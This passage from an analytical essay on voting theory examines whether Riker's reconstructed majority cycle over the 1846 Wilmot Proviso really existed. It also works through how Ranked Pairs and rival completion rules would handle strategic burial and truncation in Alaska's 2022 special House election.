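| Border Whigs | 3 | B, P, N or B, N, P |
| Southern and border Whigs | 16 | P, N, B |

Two groups have two possible rankings. Brams and colleagues divide each of them evenly, which is why half a member appears on each side of one comparison. The majorities form a cycle:

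| Majority | Votes | Margin | Ranked Pairs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bill over no bill | 129½ to 42½ | 87 | Lock |
| No bill over bill with ban | 107 to 65 | 42 | Lock |
| Bill with ban over plain bill | 93 to 79 | 14 | Skip |

Ranked Pairs would rank the plain bill first, no bill second, and the bill with the ban last. The result is the same however the two uncertain groups divide, because the three majorities stay in the same order of strength. Unlike the cycles in Minneapolis and Oakland, this one does not depend on a tiny margin. At least eight members would have had to change their minds about the ban to make the plain bill the Condorcet winner.

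### Power over the order of votes

A legislature does not normally collect rankings. It votes on two options, drops the loser, and puts the winner against the next option. If there is a Condorcet winner and members vote for the option they prefer each time, that option wins in any order. In a cycle, the order decides the result. With Riker's rankings, there are three possible agendas:

| First vote | Then the winner faces | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
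|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bill or bill with ban | No bill | No bill | Plain bill |
| Plain bill or no bill | Bill with ban | Bill with ban | No bill |
| Bill with ban or no bill | Plain bill | Plain bill | Bill with ban |

When members vote sincerely, the option that enters last always wins, because the first vote eliminates the only option that could have beaten it.

Members who look ahead would vote differently. In the first agenda, they know that the bill with the ban would lose the second vote and the plain bill would win it, so a vote for the ban is in effect a vote for no bill. Because the Free Soil Democrats prefer the plain bill to no bill, they should vote against their own amendment, and the plain bill then passes. Foresight changes the result of every agenda, but whoever sets the order of votes can still get any of the three outcomes.

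In practice, nobody in the House could choose freely among these agendas. Legislatures usually vote on amendments first and then on the whole bill, which is the first agenda in the table. But Grofman's *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* analyses two ways to manipulate a committee besides changing the order of votes: adding or removing options, and misrepresenting one's own preferences. On Riker's numbers, the plain bill would have passed easily if nobody had proposed the ban, so an official able to keep the amendment off the floor could have saved Polk's appropriation without changing any member's mind.

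### The majority that nobody observed

If members had followed Riker's rankings, the House would have added the ban and then rejected the amended bill by 107 to 65, but it passed the amended bill. The final vote on a bill is a choice between that bill and nothing, so the House voted the opposite way from one of the three majorities in Riker's cycle.

The other two majorities are better supported. Brams and colleagues treat the ban's victory over the plain bill as an actual event. The plain bill's victory over no bill is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since reversing it would require about 44 of the 51 Free Soil Democrats to prefer no bill.

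There is also some direct evidence of what their leader, Wilmot, wanted. He visited President Polk in December 1846. According to Polk's diary, quoted at length in *David Wilmot Confers With President Polk* (elektratig, 2010), Wilmot was entirely willing to vote for the money without the ban, but would feel bound to support the ban if someone else proposed it. This is the ranking Riker gave the Free Soil Democrats: the bill with the ban first, then the plain bill, then no bill. But it is one man's private statement to a president of his own party, four months after the vote, so it can't settle what the other 50 wanted.

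The cycle depends mainly on the 39 northern antiwar Whigs. Riker assumes they preferred no bill to a bill with the ban, presumably because they opposed the war and did not want to pay for its gains. If 22 of them instead preferred the bill with the ban, that bill would beat no bill by 87 to 85. It already beats the plain bill, so it would be the Condorcet winner and there would be no cycle. The number needed could range from 18 to 26, depending on how the border Democrats divide.

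It is hard to infer how these Whigs ranked the two options. They opposed both the war and the spread of slavery, and a bill with the ban would have funded the war while restricting the spread of slavery. Such a bill might also have had no practical effect. Polk told Wilmot that he would not use money that carried the restriction. He added that every senator from a slave state would have to oppose a treaty containing it, and that a third of the Senate could block one. An antiwar Whig who expected this could have voted for the bill to oppose slavery, without thinking it would bring in any territory.

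A defender of Riker could use the same facts to explain the House vote. Some Whigs may have preferred no bill but voted for the amended one because they expected it to fail later. This explanation requires separate evidence that members' true preferences differed from their votes.

The political theorist Gerry Mackie examines Riker's cases in detail in *Democracy Defended* (2003). In the chapter on the proviso, *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, he argues that Riker misread the vote in the congressional record and that a corrected reading shows no cycle. Mackie also rejects Riker's claim that the House ended up with the option its members wanted least because majority rule was unstable. He attributes the appropriation's failure in 1846 to "mischiefs and blunders". This fits what happened in the Senate, where a delaying tactic went wrong and no majority ever rejected the bill.

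Polk renewed his request in 1847, this time for $3 million. Ann Arbor District Library's *The Wilmot Proviso Lost*, a newspaper report from that year, describes the House votes on the last day of the session. Members sitting as a committee first added the ban by 98 to 60, with several southern Whigs not voting. The full House then rejected the ban by 102 to 97, refused by 114 to 87 to set the bill aside, and passed it without the ban. The plain bill therefore beat both alternatives, so there was no top cycle by then, whether or not there had been one in August 1846.

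Ranked Pairs also chooses this option from Riker's 1846 rankings, but the agreement doesn't show that those rankings were right. Members had had months to change their minds, and if the bill with the ban was the Condorcet winner in August, Ranked Pairs would have chosen that bill instead.

Other reconstructed cycles have similar weaknesses. Riker also found one in the presidential election of 1860, but Saunders (2005) points out that his result depends on assuming that Lincoln's voters ranked John Bell above Stephen Douglas. Brams and colleagues discuss a third case, the Revenue Act of 1932, in which John Blydenburgh found a cycle among three tax provisions. The House voted on the provisions one after another, each time against whatever it had already accepted, and never compared the three directly, so this cycle also depends on inferred preferences.

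Without full rankings, the cycle of 1846 is at best unproven, because it depends on an inferred majority that the House's own vote contradicts.

### Does "the will of the people" mean anything?

Riker's larger argument does not depend on the proviso alone. He argued that the same preferences can produce different winners under different voting rules, so a result reflects the rule as well as the voters' views. He also argued that cycles let politicians manipulate the result, and that we can't tell which results were manipulated because we normally see how people voted and not what they wanted. He called this kind of manipulation *heresthetic*. It includes changing the agenda and introducing a new issue to split an existing majority, as Wilmot's amendment split the Democrats.

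Riker concluded that voting cannot reveal a popular will. He called the belief that it can "populism", and used "liberalism" for the more modest view that elections are valuable because they let citizens remove officials from power.

His own rankings for the House allow a test of the first part:

| Rule | Plain bill | Bill with ban | No bill | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 77 | 54 | 41 | Plain bill |
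| Borda count (points) | 208½ | 158 | 149½ | Plain bill |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 79 | 93 | Eliminated | Bill with ban |
| Ranked Pairs | First | Third | Second | Plain bill |

The choice of rule matters here, since an instant runoff chooses differently from the other three rules. But those three agree with each other even though there is a cycle. Mackie, in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, argues that reasonable rules usually agree in practice because people's rankings are at least mildly correlated. The survey evidence supports this, as the Borda count picked the Condorcet winner more than nine times out of ten.

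Theory supports the second part. Black's theorem guarantees a Condorcet winner when all positions fit on one line. In 1967, the economist Charles Plott showed that when policy has two or more dimensions and the number of voters is odd, a policy can usually be unbeatable only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters pair off around it, with the two in each pair wanting to move policy in exactly opposite directions. Real opinions almost never balance this way. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that if voters prefer policies closer to their ideals and no policy is unbeatable, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

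A committee of three shows how this works. Suppose it has to decide how much to change two budgets. Member 1 wants no change in either. Member 2 wants to add 60 to the first budget and nothing to the second, and member 3 wants the reverse. Each votes for whichever proposal is closer to that ideal:

| Proposal (first budget, second budget) | Distance from member 1 | Distance from member 2 | Distance from member 3 | Members who prefer it to the previous proposal |
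|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20, +20 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | |
| +39, +39 | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 2 and 3 |
| +39, −38 | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | 1 and 2 |
| +97, +20 | 99.0 | 42.1 | 104.9 | 2 and 3 |
| −96, +20 | 98.1 | 157.3 | 104.0 | 1 and 3 |

After four majority votes, the committee has reached a policy that all three members consider worse than the one they started with. Each new proposal is made by reflecting the last one across the line between two members' ideals, then moving it slightly closer to both. Those two members gain a little, and the third usually loses a lot.

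The example requires one person to control every proposal and the members to accept tiny gains without asking where the next vote will lead. If anyone could propose going back to the start, the members would vote for it unanimously. The political scientist Bernard Grofman expects most outcomes with two or three dimensions to be fairly central and stable, even when a cycle could in theory include extreme policies. McKelvey's theorem shows which outcomes majority votes could permit, but not how often anyone achieves them.

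As Ingham (2013) notes, most of Riker's critics have attacked his factual premise, and Mackie's *Democracy Defended* does so in the most detail. Mackie concludes that almost every published example of a cycle is mistaken and that none should trouble a supporter of democracy. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, finds Mackie stronger on the facts than on the theory. That seems fair, because showing that a particular cycle did not happen does not refute the theorems, though it does remove the main reason for thinking they describe ordinary politics.

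*Public Choice Defended*, a critical review of Mackie's book, also warns against exaggerating what theorists like Riker claim. The usual claim about cycles is only that none of the outcomes that could win majority support is stable, whereas a dictator can impose a rule that no majority would support.

### Nobody loses every vote

In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Nicholas Miller questions whether cycles are a defect. Both sides so far have treated them as one and disagreed about how common they are. Miller compares social choice theory with pluralism, a school of political thought that values shifting alliances among many groups. Pluralists think a democracy is secure when opponents on one issue are allies on another. Miller argues that the patterns of preference behind these alliances are essentially the same ones that produce cycles.

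Miller (1992) explains in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* that the connection is partly a matter of logic. A *permanent loser* is someone who disagrees with the majority on every pair of options. If there is such a person, the majority's preferences are the exact reverse of that person's ranking. A reversed ranking is still a ranking, so the majority's preferences can't form a cycle. So when there is a cycle, there are no permanent losers.

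In Riker's account of the House, the Southern Democrats lose when the bill with the ban faces the plain bill, but they win the other two comparisons. The Free Soil Democrats lose only when the bill with the ban faces no bill, and the antiwar Whigs lose only when the plain bill faces no bill. Even the smallest groups win one of the three comparisons. Every member has some reason to keep taking part, because a different pairing or a new alliance could bring a better result.

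The opposite case is a society with two hostile blocs. If 60 people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40 rank them C, B, A, then A is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. But the 40 lose every head-to-head vote, and changing the order of the votes cannot help them. A theorist who looks only for a stable outcome would not count this as a problem.

Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish between a stable outcome, which no majority would replace, and a stable political system, whose basic rules people are willing to accept. In their terms, Miller suggests that unstable outcomes can help keep a political system stable.

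This is a good reason not to regard every cycle as a failure, but it does not make cycles necessary for protecting minorities. Miller himself shows that with four or more options, there may be no permanent losers even when the majorities form a straightforward ranking. A moderate Condorcet winner can also give most groups part of what they want. Losing one comparison can matter far more than winning two others, so we learn little about who was protected by counting victories.

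The proviso is an awkward example for Miller's view in any case. The people with the most at stake were those who were or might be enslaved in the new territories, and they had no votes in the House and gained nothing from its shifting alliances. Reopening the question did not reconcile the two sides either. Congress fought over slavery in the new territories until the Compromise of 1850, and the Civil War began within 15 years of Wilmot's amendment. Riker blamed the war partly on politicians who introduced slavery as a new issue to break up an existing majority. Mackie rejects this account too. If he is right that there was no cycle in 1846, the later conflict is not evidence for or against Miller's view.

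### What a fixed rule would settle

Ranked Pairs would remove the power that comes from setting the order of votes, because members would rank all the options at once. With Riker's numbers, the plain bill would win whether or not Wilmot's amendment was on the ballot.

Someone would still have to decide which options go on the ballot. That is easy when there are three, but a budget or a treaty has far more possible versions than members can rank. Part of the agenda-setter's power would pass to whoever draws up the shortlist.

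Members could also still misrepresent their preferences. On Riker's rankings, Ranked Pairs would choose the plain bill, which is the antiwar Whigs' last choice. If 22 of the 39 antiwar Whigs moved the bill with the ban above no bill on their ballots, it would appear to be the Condorcet winner and pass, a result that all 39 prefer to the plain bill. Riker is right that some manipulation cannot be detected. The count would not reveal the cycle, because these ballots would look exactly like those of members who sincerely preferred the bill with the ban. For the same reason, we cannot be certain from the votes of 1846 what those Whigs wanted.

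As in Oakland, a majority could still object to the winner, because 93 of the 172 members would have preferred the ban to the plain bill. The strength of the other two majorities is a better reason to overrule those 93 members than the order in which a chairman happened to call the votes, but another reasonable rule could choose a different winner, as an instant runoff does. The size of a majority also doesn't measure how much is at stake for the people on either side.

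Ranked Pairs therefore addresses Riker's complaint about the agenda much better than his complaint about the popular will, because in a cycle no single option is what "the majority" wants. As Miller points out, a unique majority is certain to exist only when there is one question with two possible answers.

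## Alaska 2022: could voters create a cycle on purpose?

Most of the public ballots that researchers have searched for cycles come from instant-runoff elections, where creating a cycle achieves nothing. Under a Condorcet method, a group whose favourite would lose to the Condorcet winner can sometimes gain by making that winner appear to lose to somebody else. Voters can try this through *burial*, insincerely ranking a strong rival below a weaker candidate, or through the milder tactic of *truncation*, leaving the rival off the ballot. If many voters used these tactics, the low rate of cycles in past elections would be a poor guide to elections under Ranked Pairs.

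The special election for Alaska's only US House seat, on 16 August 2022, is a good case for testing both tactics. The winner, Mary Peltola, would have lost under any Condorcet method, so her supporters would have had a reason to try these tactics.

### A Condorcet winner who came third

The election filled the seat of Don Young, who had died in office, and was the first in Alaska to use instant-runoff voting, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans: Sarah Palin, a former governor, and the less polarizing Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, give the full rankings, leaving out write-in candidates:

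| First choice | Ballots | Begich next | Palin next | Peltola next | Neither ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 53,810 | | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | | 23,747 |

The instant runoff eliminated Begich, who had the fewest first choices, and Peltola then beat Palin. But Begich beats both of them head-to-head. Against Palin, he has his own 53,810 ballots and the 47,407 that rank Peltola first and him second. Against Peltola, he has his own ballots and 34,049 from Palin's supporters.

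| Majority | Votes | Margin | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich over Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 37,599 | 23,747 |
| Begich over Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 8,408 | 21,272 |
| Peltola over Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 5,240 | 11,290 |

Begich is therefore the Condorcet winner, and Ranked Pairs would have elected him. Graham-Squire and McCune warn that their totals may differ very slightly from the election office's, but not by enough to affect the result.

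Peltola stayed in the race until the end, so the count never used her supporters' lower rankings. Those voters had no reason to misstate their lower rankings, so the following calculations treat the rankings as sincere. The calculations are hypothetical because nobody knows how Alaskans would have voted under Ranked Pairs.

### Burying Begich

Suppose some of the 47,407 people who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had put Palin second instead. Each switch takes a vote from Begich and gives one to Palin, so it cuts Begich's 37,599-vote lead over Palin by two. After 18,800 switches, Palin beats Begich by one vote. Begich still beats Peltola, and Peltola still beats Palin, so the majorities form a cycle.

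The winner then depends on which of the three majorities is the weakest, because Ranked Pairs skips that one:

| Voters who bury Begich | Palin against Begich | Palin's margin | Winner by margins | Winner by winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,618 to 101,217 | −37,599 | Begich | Begich |
| 18,800 | 82,418 to 82,417 | 1 | Begich | Begich |
| 21,420 | 85,038 to 79,797 | 5,241 | Palin | Begich |
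| 24,242 | 87,860 to 76,975 | 10,885 | Palin | Peltola |
| 47,407 | 111,025 to 53,810 | 57,215 | Palin | Peltola |

When majorities are ranked by margin, Palin's new majority over Begich is the weakest at first, so the count skips it and Begich wins. Once 21,420 voters have switched, Palin's margin over Begich exceeds Peltola's margin over Palin, which is 5,240. The count then skips Peltola's majority instead and locks Palin over Begich and Begich over Peltola. Palin wins, although she is the true last choice of everyone who switched.

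When majorities are measured by margin, Peltola can't win, however many of these voters switch. She would need Begich's majority over her to be the weakest of the three in the cycle. But its margin of 8,408 is larger than her own margin over Palin, and burying Begich changes neither margin.

If majorities are measured by winning votes, Begich's over Peltola (87,859) is weaker than Peltola's over Palin (91,266). This differs from the order by margin because almost twice as many voters left the Begich–Peltola comparison blank as left Peltola–Palin blank. Once 24,242 people switch, Palin's majority over Begich passes 87,859, so the count skips Begich's majority over Peltola and Peltola wins. The tactic works if anywhere from just over half to all of the 47,407 take part.

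### Leaving Begich unranked

Now suppose that these voters rank only Peltola. Each takes a vote from Begich but gives none to Palin, so a cycle requires 37,600 of them. If all 47,407 do it, the count is as follows:

| Majority | Votes | Margin | Count by margins | Count by winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palin over Begich | 63,618 to 53,810 | 9,808 | Lock | Skip |
| Begich over Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 8,408 | Lock | Lock |
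| Peltola over Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 5,240 | Skip | Lock |

Palin wins if majorities are measured by margins, as she would whenever at least 42,840 voters truncated their ballots. Begich wins if majorities are measured by winning votes, because truncation does not add to the 63,618 votes for Palin over Begich, so that majority remains the weakest.

In this election, truncation is harmless under winning votes, but Peltola's supporters can gain from burial. Under margins, they cannot gain from burial, but truncation can make Begich lose. Enough burial under margins would also defeat Begich, but it would elect Palin, the worst result for Peltola's supporters, so few of them should be tempted to try it.

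That deterrent depends on a small difference in the ballots. If 1,585 of Palin's supporters had ranked Peltola second instead of Begich, Begich would still have been the Condorcet winner, but his margin over Peltola would have fallen to 5,238, just below Peltola's margin over Palin. Either tactic could then have elected Peltola under margins, while truncation would still have failed under winning votes. Alaska therefore doesn't show that margins generally prevent burial.

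Voters may also truncate their ballots without any tactical aim. In the real election, 56,309 people (30%) ranked only one candidate, even though doing so gave them no advantage. A rule that lets blank rankings change the winner can therefore be a problem even if everyone votes honestly.

### Would voters do it?

The Alaska figures support Kok and colleagues' objection to relying on ballots cast under other voting systems. The real ballots contain no cycle, but one group of voters could have created one and, under the winning-votes version, gained from it. Adding more instant-runoff elections to the collections would not answer the objection.

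Foley and Maskin (2025), a legal scholar and an economist, want American states to try Condorcet voting, but they accept that strategic voting could make the past evidence misleading. They list how serious the threat is in practice among the open research questions. They also caution that the voting rule affects who runs. Centrists who expect to lose an instant runoff may stay out of the race but might enter under a Condorcet method. More elections might then resemble Alaska's, with a Condorcet winner who has few first-choice votes.

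There are several reasons to doubt that burial would be common. Changing the Alaska result would have required 24,242 voters to rank Palin above a candidate they preferred to her. A campaign could ask its supporters to do this, but it would be hard to ask so many without the other campaigns finding out.

The actual result would have changed if 2,582 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two. Begich would have overtaken Palin by one vote, and the instant runoff would have eliminated her. Begich would then have beaten Peltola, a result these voters preferred. Moving a more electable candidate up the ballot to help them win is called *compromising*. Too few voters did this to change the result, even though it required about a ninth as many voters as successful burial. That is only weak evidence about burial, because these voters may not have known that Palin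 would lose the final round.

Peltola's supporters would also have needed good information. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) notes that insincere voting usually helps a voter only if they can accurately guess how others will vote. Burying Begich helps Peltola only if she beats Palin, which she did by three percentage points. In a poll of 1,000 people who prefer one of the two, sampling error alone typically shifts the lead by about that much. If Palin had been ahead of Peltola, burial on this scale would have made Palin the Condorcet winner.

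Other voters can respond too. When defeats are measured by winning votes, the tactic works only because Peltola has 3,407 more votes against Palin than Begich has against Peltola. If 3,408 of the 21,272 people who ranked only Palin had added Begich as their second choice, Peltola could not have won, however many of her supporters buried Begich. Begich would have won if fewer than 27,648 of her supporters had buried him, and Palin if more had. Adding Begich would have been an honest ranking for any Palin voter who preferred him to Peltola.

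Begich's supporters could also have retaliated. If 3,408 of those who ranked Peltola second had left her off their ballots, her majority over Palin would have been weaker than Begich's majority over Peltola. In that case, 24,242 people burying Begich would have elected Palin. The threat is risky because Palin is the last choice of the people making it, but a campaign planning to bury Begich would have to predict its opponents' tactics as well as their preferences.

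These replies make successful burial look difficult, but some voters might still attempt it. A failed attempt could elect a candidate whom most voters consider worse than either of the others. That is arguably a bigger danger than Peltola winning through successful burial, since she at least had the most first choices.

### Organisations that already use Condorcet methods

One test is the Wikimedia Foundation's election for a board seat in June 2008. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the Schulze method. Kok and colleagues report that, in the 3,019 ballots, Ting Chen beat each of the 14 other candidates by at least 208 votes. The only cycle they report was among the candidates in sixth to ninth place, so it could not affect who won the seat. The narrowest majority in that cycle was 745 to 737.

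We would expect this if most ballots were sincere, but one election with a clear winner is a weak test of that. A candidate that far ahead is hard to defeat by burying (ranking them insincerely low), and voters may not have thought the seat was worth the effort.

CIVS, the online polling service, advises people to vote sincerely because it considers burial hard to carry out and easy to get wrong: it can make a weak candidate look like a consensus choice. The low rate of cycles in its large nonpolitical polls is consistent with this advice, but we can't tell from ballots alone who buried a rival. Settling the question would take evidence from a series of fiercely contested public elections under a Condorcet method, which we don't yet have.

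### How often could a group change the result?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that under every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates, strategic voting can succeed in some elections. Researchers therefore compare how often different rules are *manipulable*, meaning that some group of voters could change their ballots to elect a candidate they all prefer to the sincere winner.

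Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, simulated elections with 99 voters, placing voters and candidates at random in a space with one or more dimensions. The hybrids in the title elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise eliminate candidates with few first choices, as an instant runoff does. One of them comes from Tideman himself. These are the shares of elections that some group could manipulate:

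| Rule | One dimension, three candidates | Two dimensions, three candidates | Two dimensions, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman's hybrid | 14.0% | 3.8% | 27.9% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 14.0% | 4.5% | 28.7% |
| Ranked Pairs | 15.2% | 18.9% | 60.1% |
| Plurality | 28.2% | 22.9% | 82.5% |
| Borda count | 39.5% | 42.4% | 96.4% |

Each figure comes from 10,000 simulated elections and is a lower bound, because everyone in a group had to cast the same ballot.

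Ranked Pairs resists manipulation better than plurality or the Borda count, but much worse than the hybrids when there are two dimensions. Burial can create a false cycle under a hybrid, but the cycle is then resolved by eliminating candidates based on first choices, which burial doesn't change. A group gains only if its favourite would also survive those eliminations.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, explains the difference with a model in which each voter adopts one common ranking with probability *θ* and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Let A be first in the common ranking, B a challenger, and C any other candidate:

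1. Half of the random voters prefer B to A, which is (1 − *θ*)/2 of the electorate. They can all bury A below C.
2. The voters still certain to rank A above C are those who prefer A to both B and C. They include everyone with the common ranking and a third of the random voters, or *θ* + (1 − *θ*)/3 of the electorate.
3. If this second share is larger, A has more votes against every rival than B has against A. Durand proves that B then can't win under Ranked Pairs.
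4. The condition simplifies to *θ* > 1/7.

In a large electorate, Ranked Pairs is therefore almost always manipulable if less than a seventh of voters adopt the common ranking in this way, and almost never if more do. Minimax and Schulze have the same threshold. For other rules, it can depend on the number of candidates:

| Rule | Threshold with three candidates | Threshold with five candidates |
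|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 |
| Ranked Pairs, Minimax, Schulze | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kemeny-Young, Nanson | 14.3% | 20% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% |
| Black | 25% | 25% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% |

The Alaska ballots fail the condition in step 3. Only 53,810 voters ranked Begich above both rivals, while 79,451 preferred Peltola to him. This means manipulation is possible, but not that it is guaranteed to work.

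Durand also tested the rules on rankings of films by Netflix users and on ballots from 162 American elections. Much as the model predicts, Ranked Pairs, Minimax and Schulze were manipulable about equally often, more often than instant-runoff voting but less often than Black's rule or the Borda count. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), also by Durand, gives a manipulability rate of about 4% for instant-runoff voting in both datasets.

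These rates measure how often a group could manipulate an election, whether or not any group would try. The calculation assumes that the group knows how everyone else will vote and that nobody responds to its strategy. Durand also filled in the incomplete American ballots by ordering the missing candidates at random, so the study cannot show whether margins or winning votes are safer when voters leave candidates unranked.

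### The hybrids fail in Alaska

CIVS suggests Condorcet-IRV, one of these hybrids, when organisers are worried about burial. In Alaska, it would have been a worse choice than either version of Ranked Pairs, because burial would have succeeded with fewer people. Once 18,800 of Peltola's supporters had created a cycle, the hybrid would have eliminated Begich, who had the fewest first choices, and Peltola would have beaten Palin. Truncation would also have succeeded, with 37,600 people.

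This doesn't contradict the simulations. The hybrids are strong when the Condorcet winner would also win an instant runoff, as usually happens, but weak when that candidate is a compromise with few first choices. Such candidates arise easily when voters and candidates fall along a single left-right line, which probably explains why the hybrids had almost no advantage over Ranked Pairs in the one-dimensional simulations.

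Foley and Maskin favour a different completion rule, designed for electorates that roughly fit a line. It gives each candidate a *diversity score*, the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings cast by at least 4% of voters. If there is no Condorcet winner, the rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest score. If several candidates tie for lowest, it eliminates the one with the fewest first choices. It repeats this until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others. They reason that a centrist's supporters may rank either wing second, while voters on one wing rarely rank the other wing second.

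In Alaska, Begich has a score of 3, and Palin and Peltola each have 2. If Peltola's supporters bury Begich, the rule eliminates Palin, and Begich beats Peltola. Truncation is more dangerous. If at least 39,864 people stop ranking Begich second, only one ranking with Peltola first stays above the cutoff. Her score falls to 1, so the rule eliminates her despite her 75,799 first choices, and Palin beats Begich.

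Foley and Maskin use the same election to argue that Black's rule is vulnerable to burial. In their example, 12% of voters bury Begich, and Peltola wins with a Borda score of 200.5, against 200 for Palin and 199.5 for Begich. But this result depends on rounding, which gives Peltola 41% of first choices instead of her actual 40.2%. On the full ballots, Peltola has 375,580 points and the other two have 755,912 between them. Burial only moves points from Begich to Palin, so their combined total stays more than twice Peltola's, and at least one of them always has more points than she does.

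The table shows who would win in Alaska under each rule, and how many of the 47,407 voters it would take to unseat Begich:

| Completion rule | Burial | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs by margins | Palin, from 21,420 | Palin, from 42,840 |
| Ranked Pairs by winning votes | Peltola, from 24,242 | Begich always |
| Condorcet-runoff hybrids | Peltola, from 18,800 | Peltola, from 37,600 |
| Black | Palin, from 22,212 | Palin, from 44,424 |
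| Diversity score | Begich always | Palin, from 39,864 |

Only the winning-votes version and the hybrids reward Peltola's supporters. The diversity rule does best against burial, but Foley and Maskin chose the 4% cutoff using data from Alaska and Maine, so its success here is not an independent test. The diversity rule would also be harder to justify to a losing candidate and to the public, because it can eliminate the candidate with the most first choices if her supporters' ballots are too similar.

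### Which rule should a law adopt?

Foley and Maskin argue that the choice of completion rule matters little, except as protection against strategic voting, because nearly every real election has a Condorcet winner. They cite 100 state and federal ranked-choice elections in Maine and Alaska with at least three candidates, all of which had one. Charles Munger Jr., who advocates Ranked Pairs, also thinks cycles are too rare for the completion rule to affect how voters or parties behave.

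The Alaska calculations point to a weakness in that argument. The completion rule determines whether a group can gain by creating a cycle, so a badly chosen rule could make cycles more common. Alaska gives fairly good support to Munger's preference for margins, because burying Begich could not have elected Peltola. But his main reasons for preferring Ranked Pairs to Schulze, a clearer ranking and easier checking, are unrelated to burial, and the two rules are about equally manipulable.

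Foley and Maskin propose an open primary that sends three candidates to a Condorcet election. Ranked Pairs and Minimax agree when only three candidates run, so the law could elect the candidate with the narrowest defeat if nobody beats both opponents, without mentioning locking, chains or sorted lists. Ranked Pairs is worth the extra explanation only if four or more candidates can reach the final count.

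Foley and Maskin would also replace the ranking with three direct questions: Begich or Palin, Begich or Peltola, Palin or Peltola. Results would be easy to report on election night. But a Peltola supporter could still bury Begich by choosing Palin in the first question, or leave that question blank. The law would still have to specify whether to measure the size of a win by margin or by winning votes.

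Others would keep instant-runoff voting. FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods* stresses that voters have no reason to truncate under that rule, because lower rankings cannot hurt their favourite. Burying Begich would not have helped Peltola's supporters in the real count. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, go further, arguing that Peltola was the better winner. They think it can be reasonable to keep supporters of one major candidate from deciding between two others, much as a party primary excludes members of other parties. In their view, Peltola's supporters should not have decided which Republican was stronger.

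This is a coherent idea of majority rule, but it fits oddly with a general election in which all the voters were choosing one representative. It also means that a winner can lose by gaining support. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have lost, because Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won the final round. Under Ranked Pairs, extra support of this kind cannot hurt the winner.

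Ranked Pairs is harder to defend when burial is a realistic threat, while a compromise candidate with few first choices strengthens the case against instant-runoff voting. Alaska had such a candidate, and the actual count overrode a head-to-head majority of 8,408 votes without anyone voting strategically. Burial under the winning-votes version of Ranked Pairs would have produced the same winner, but it would have taken more than 24,000 insincere ballots.
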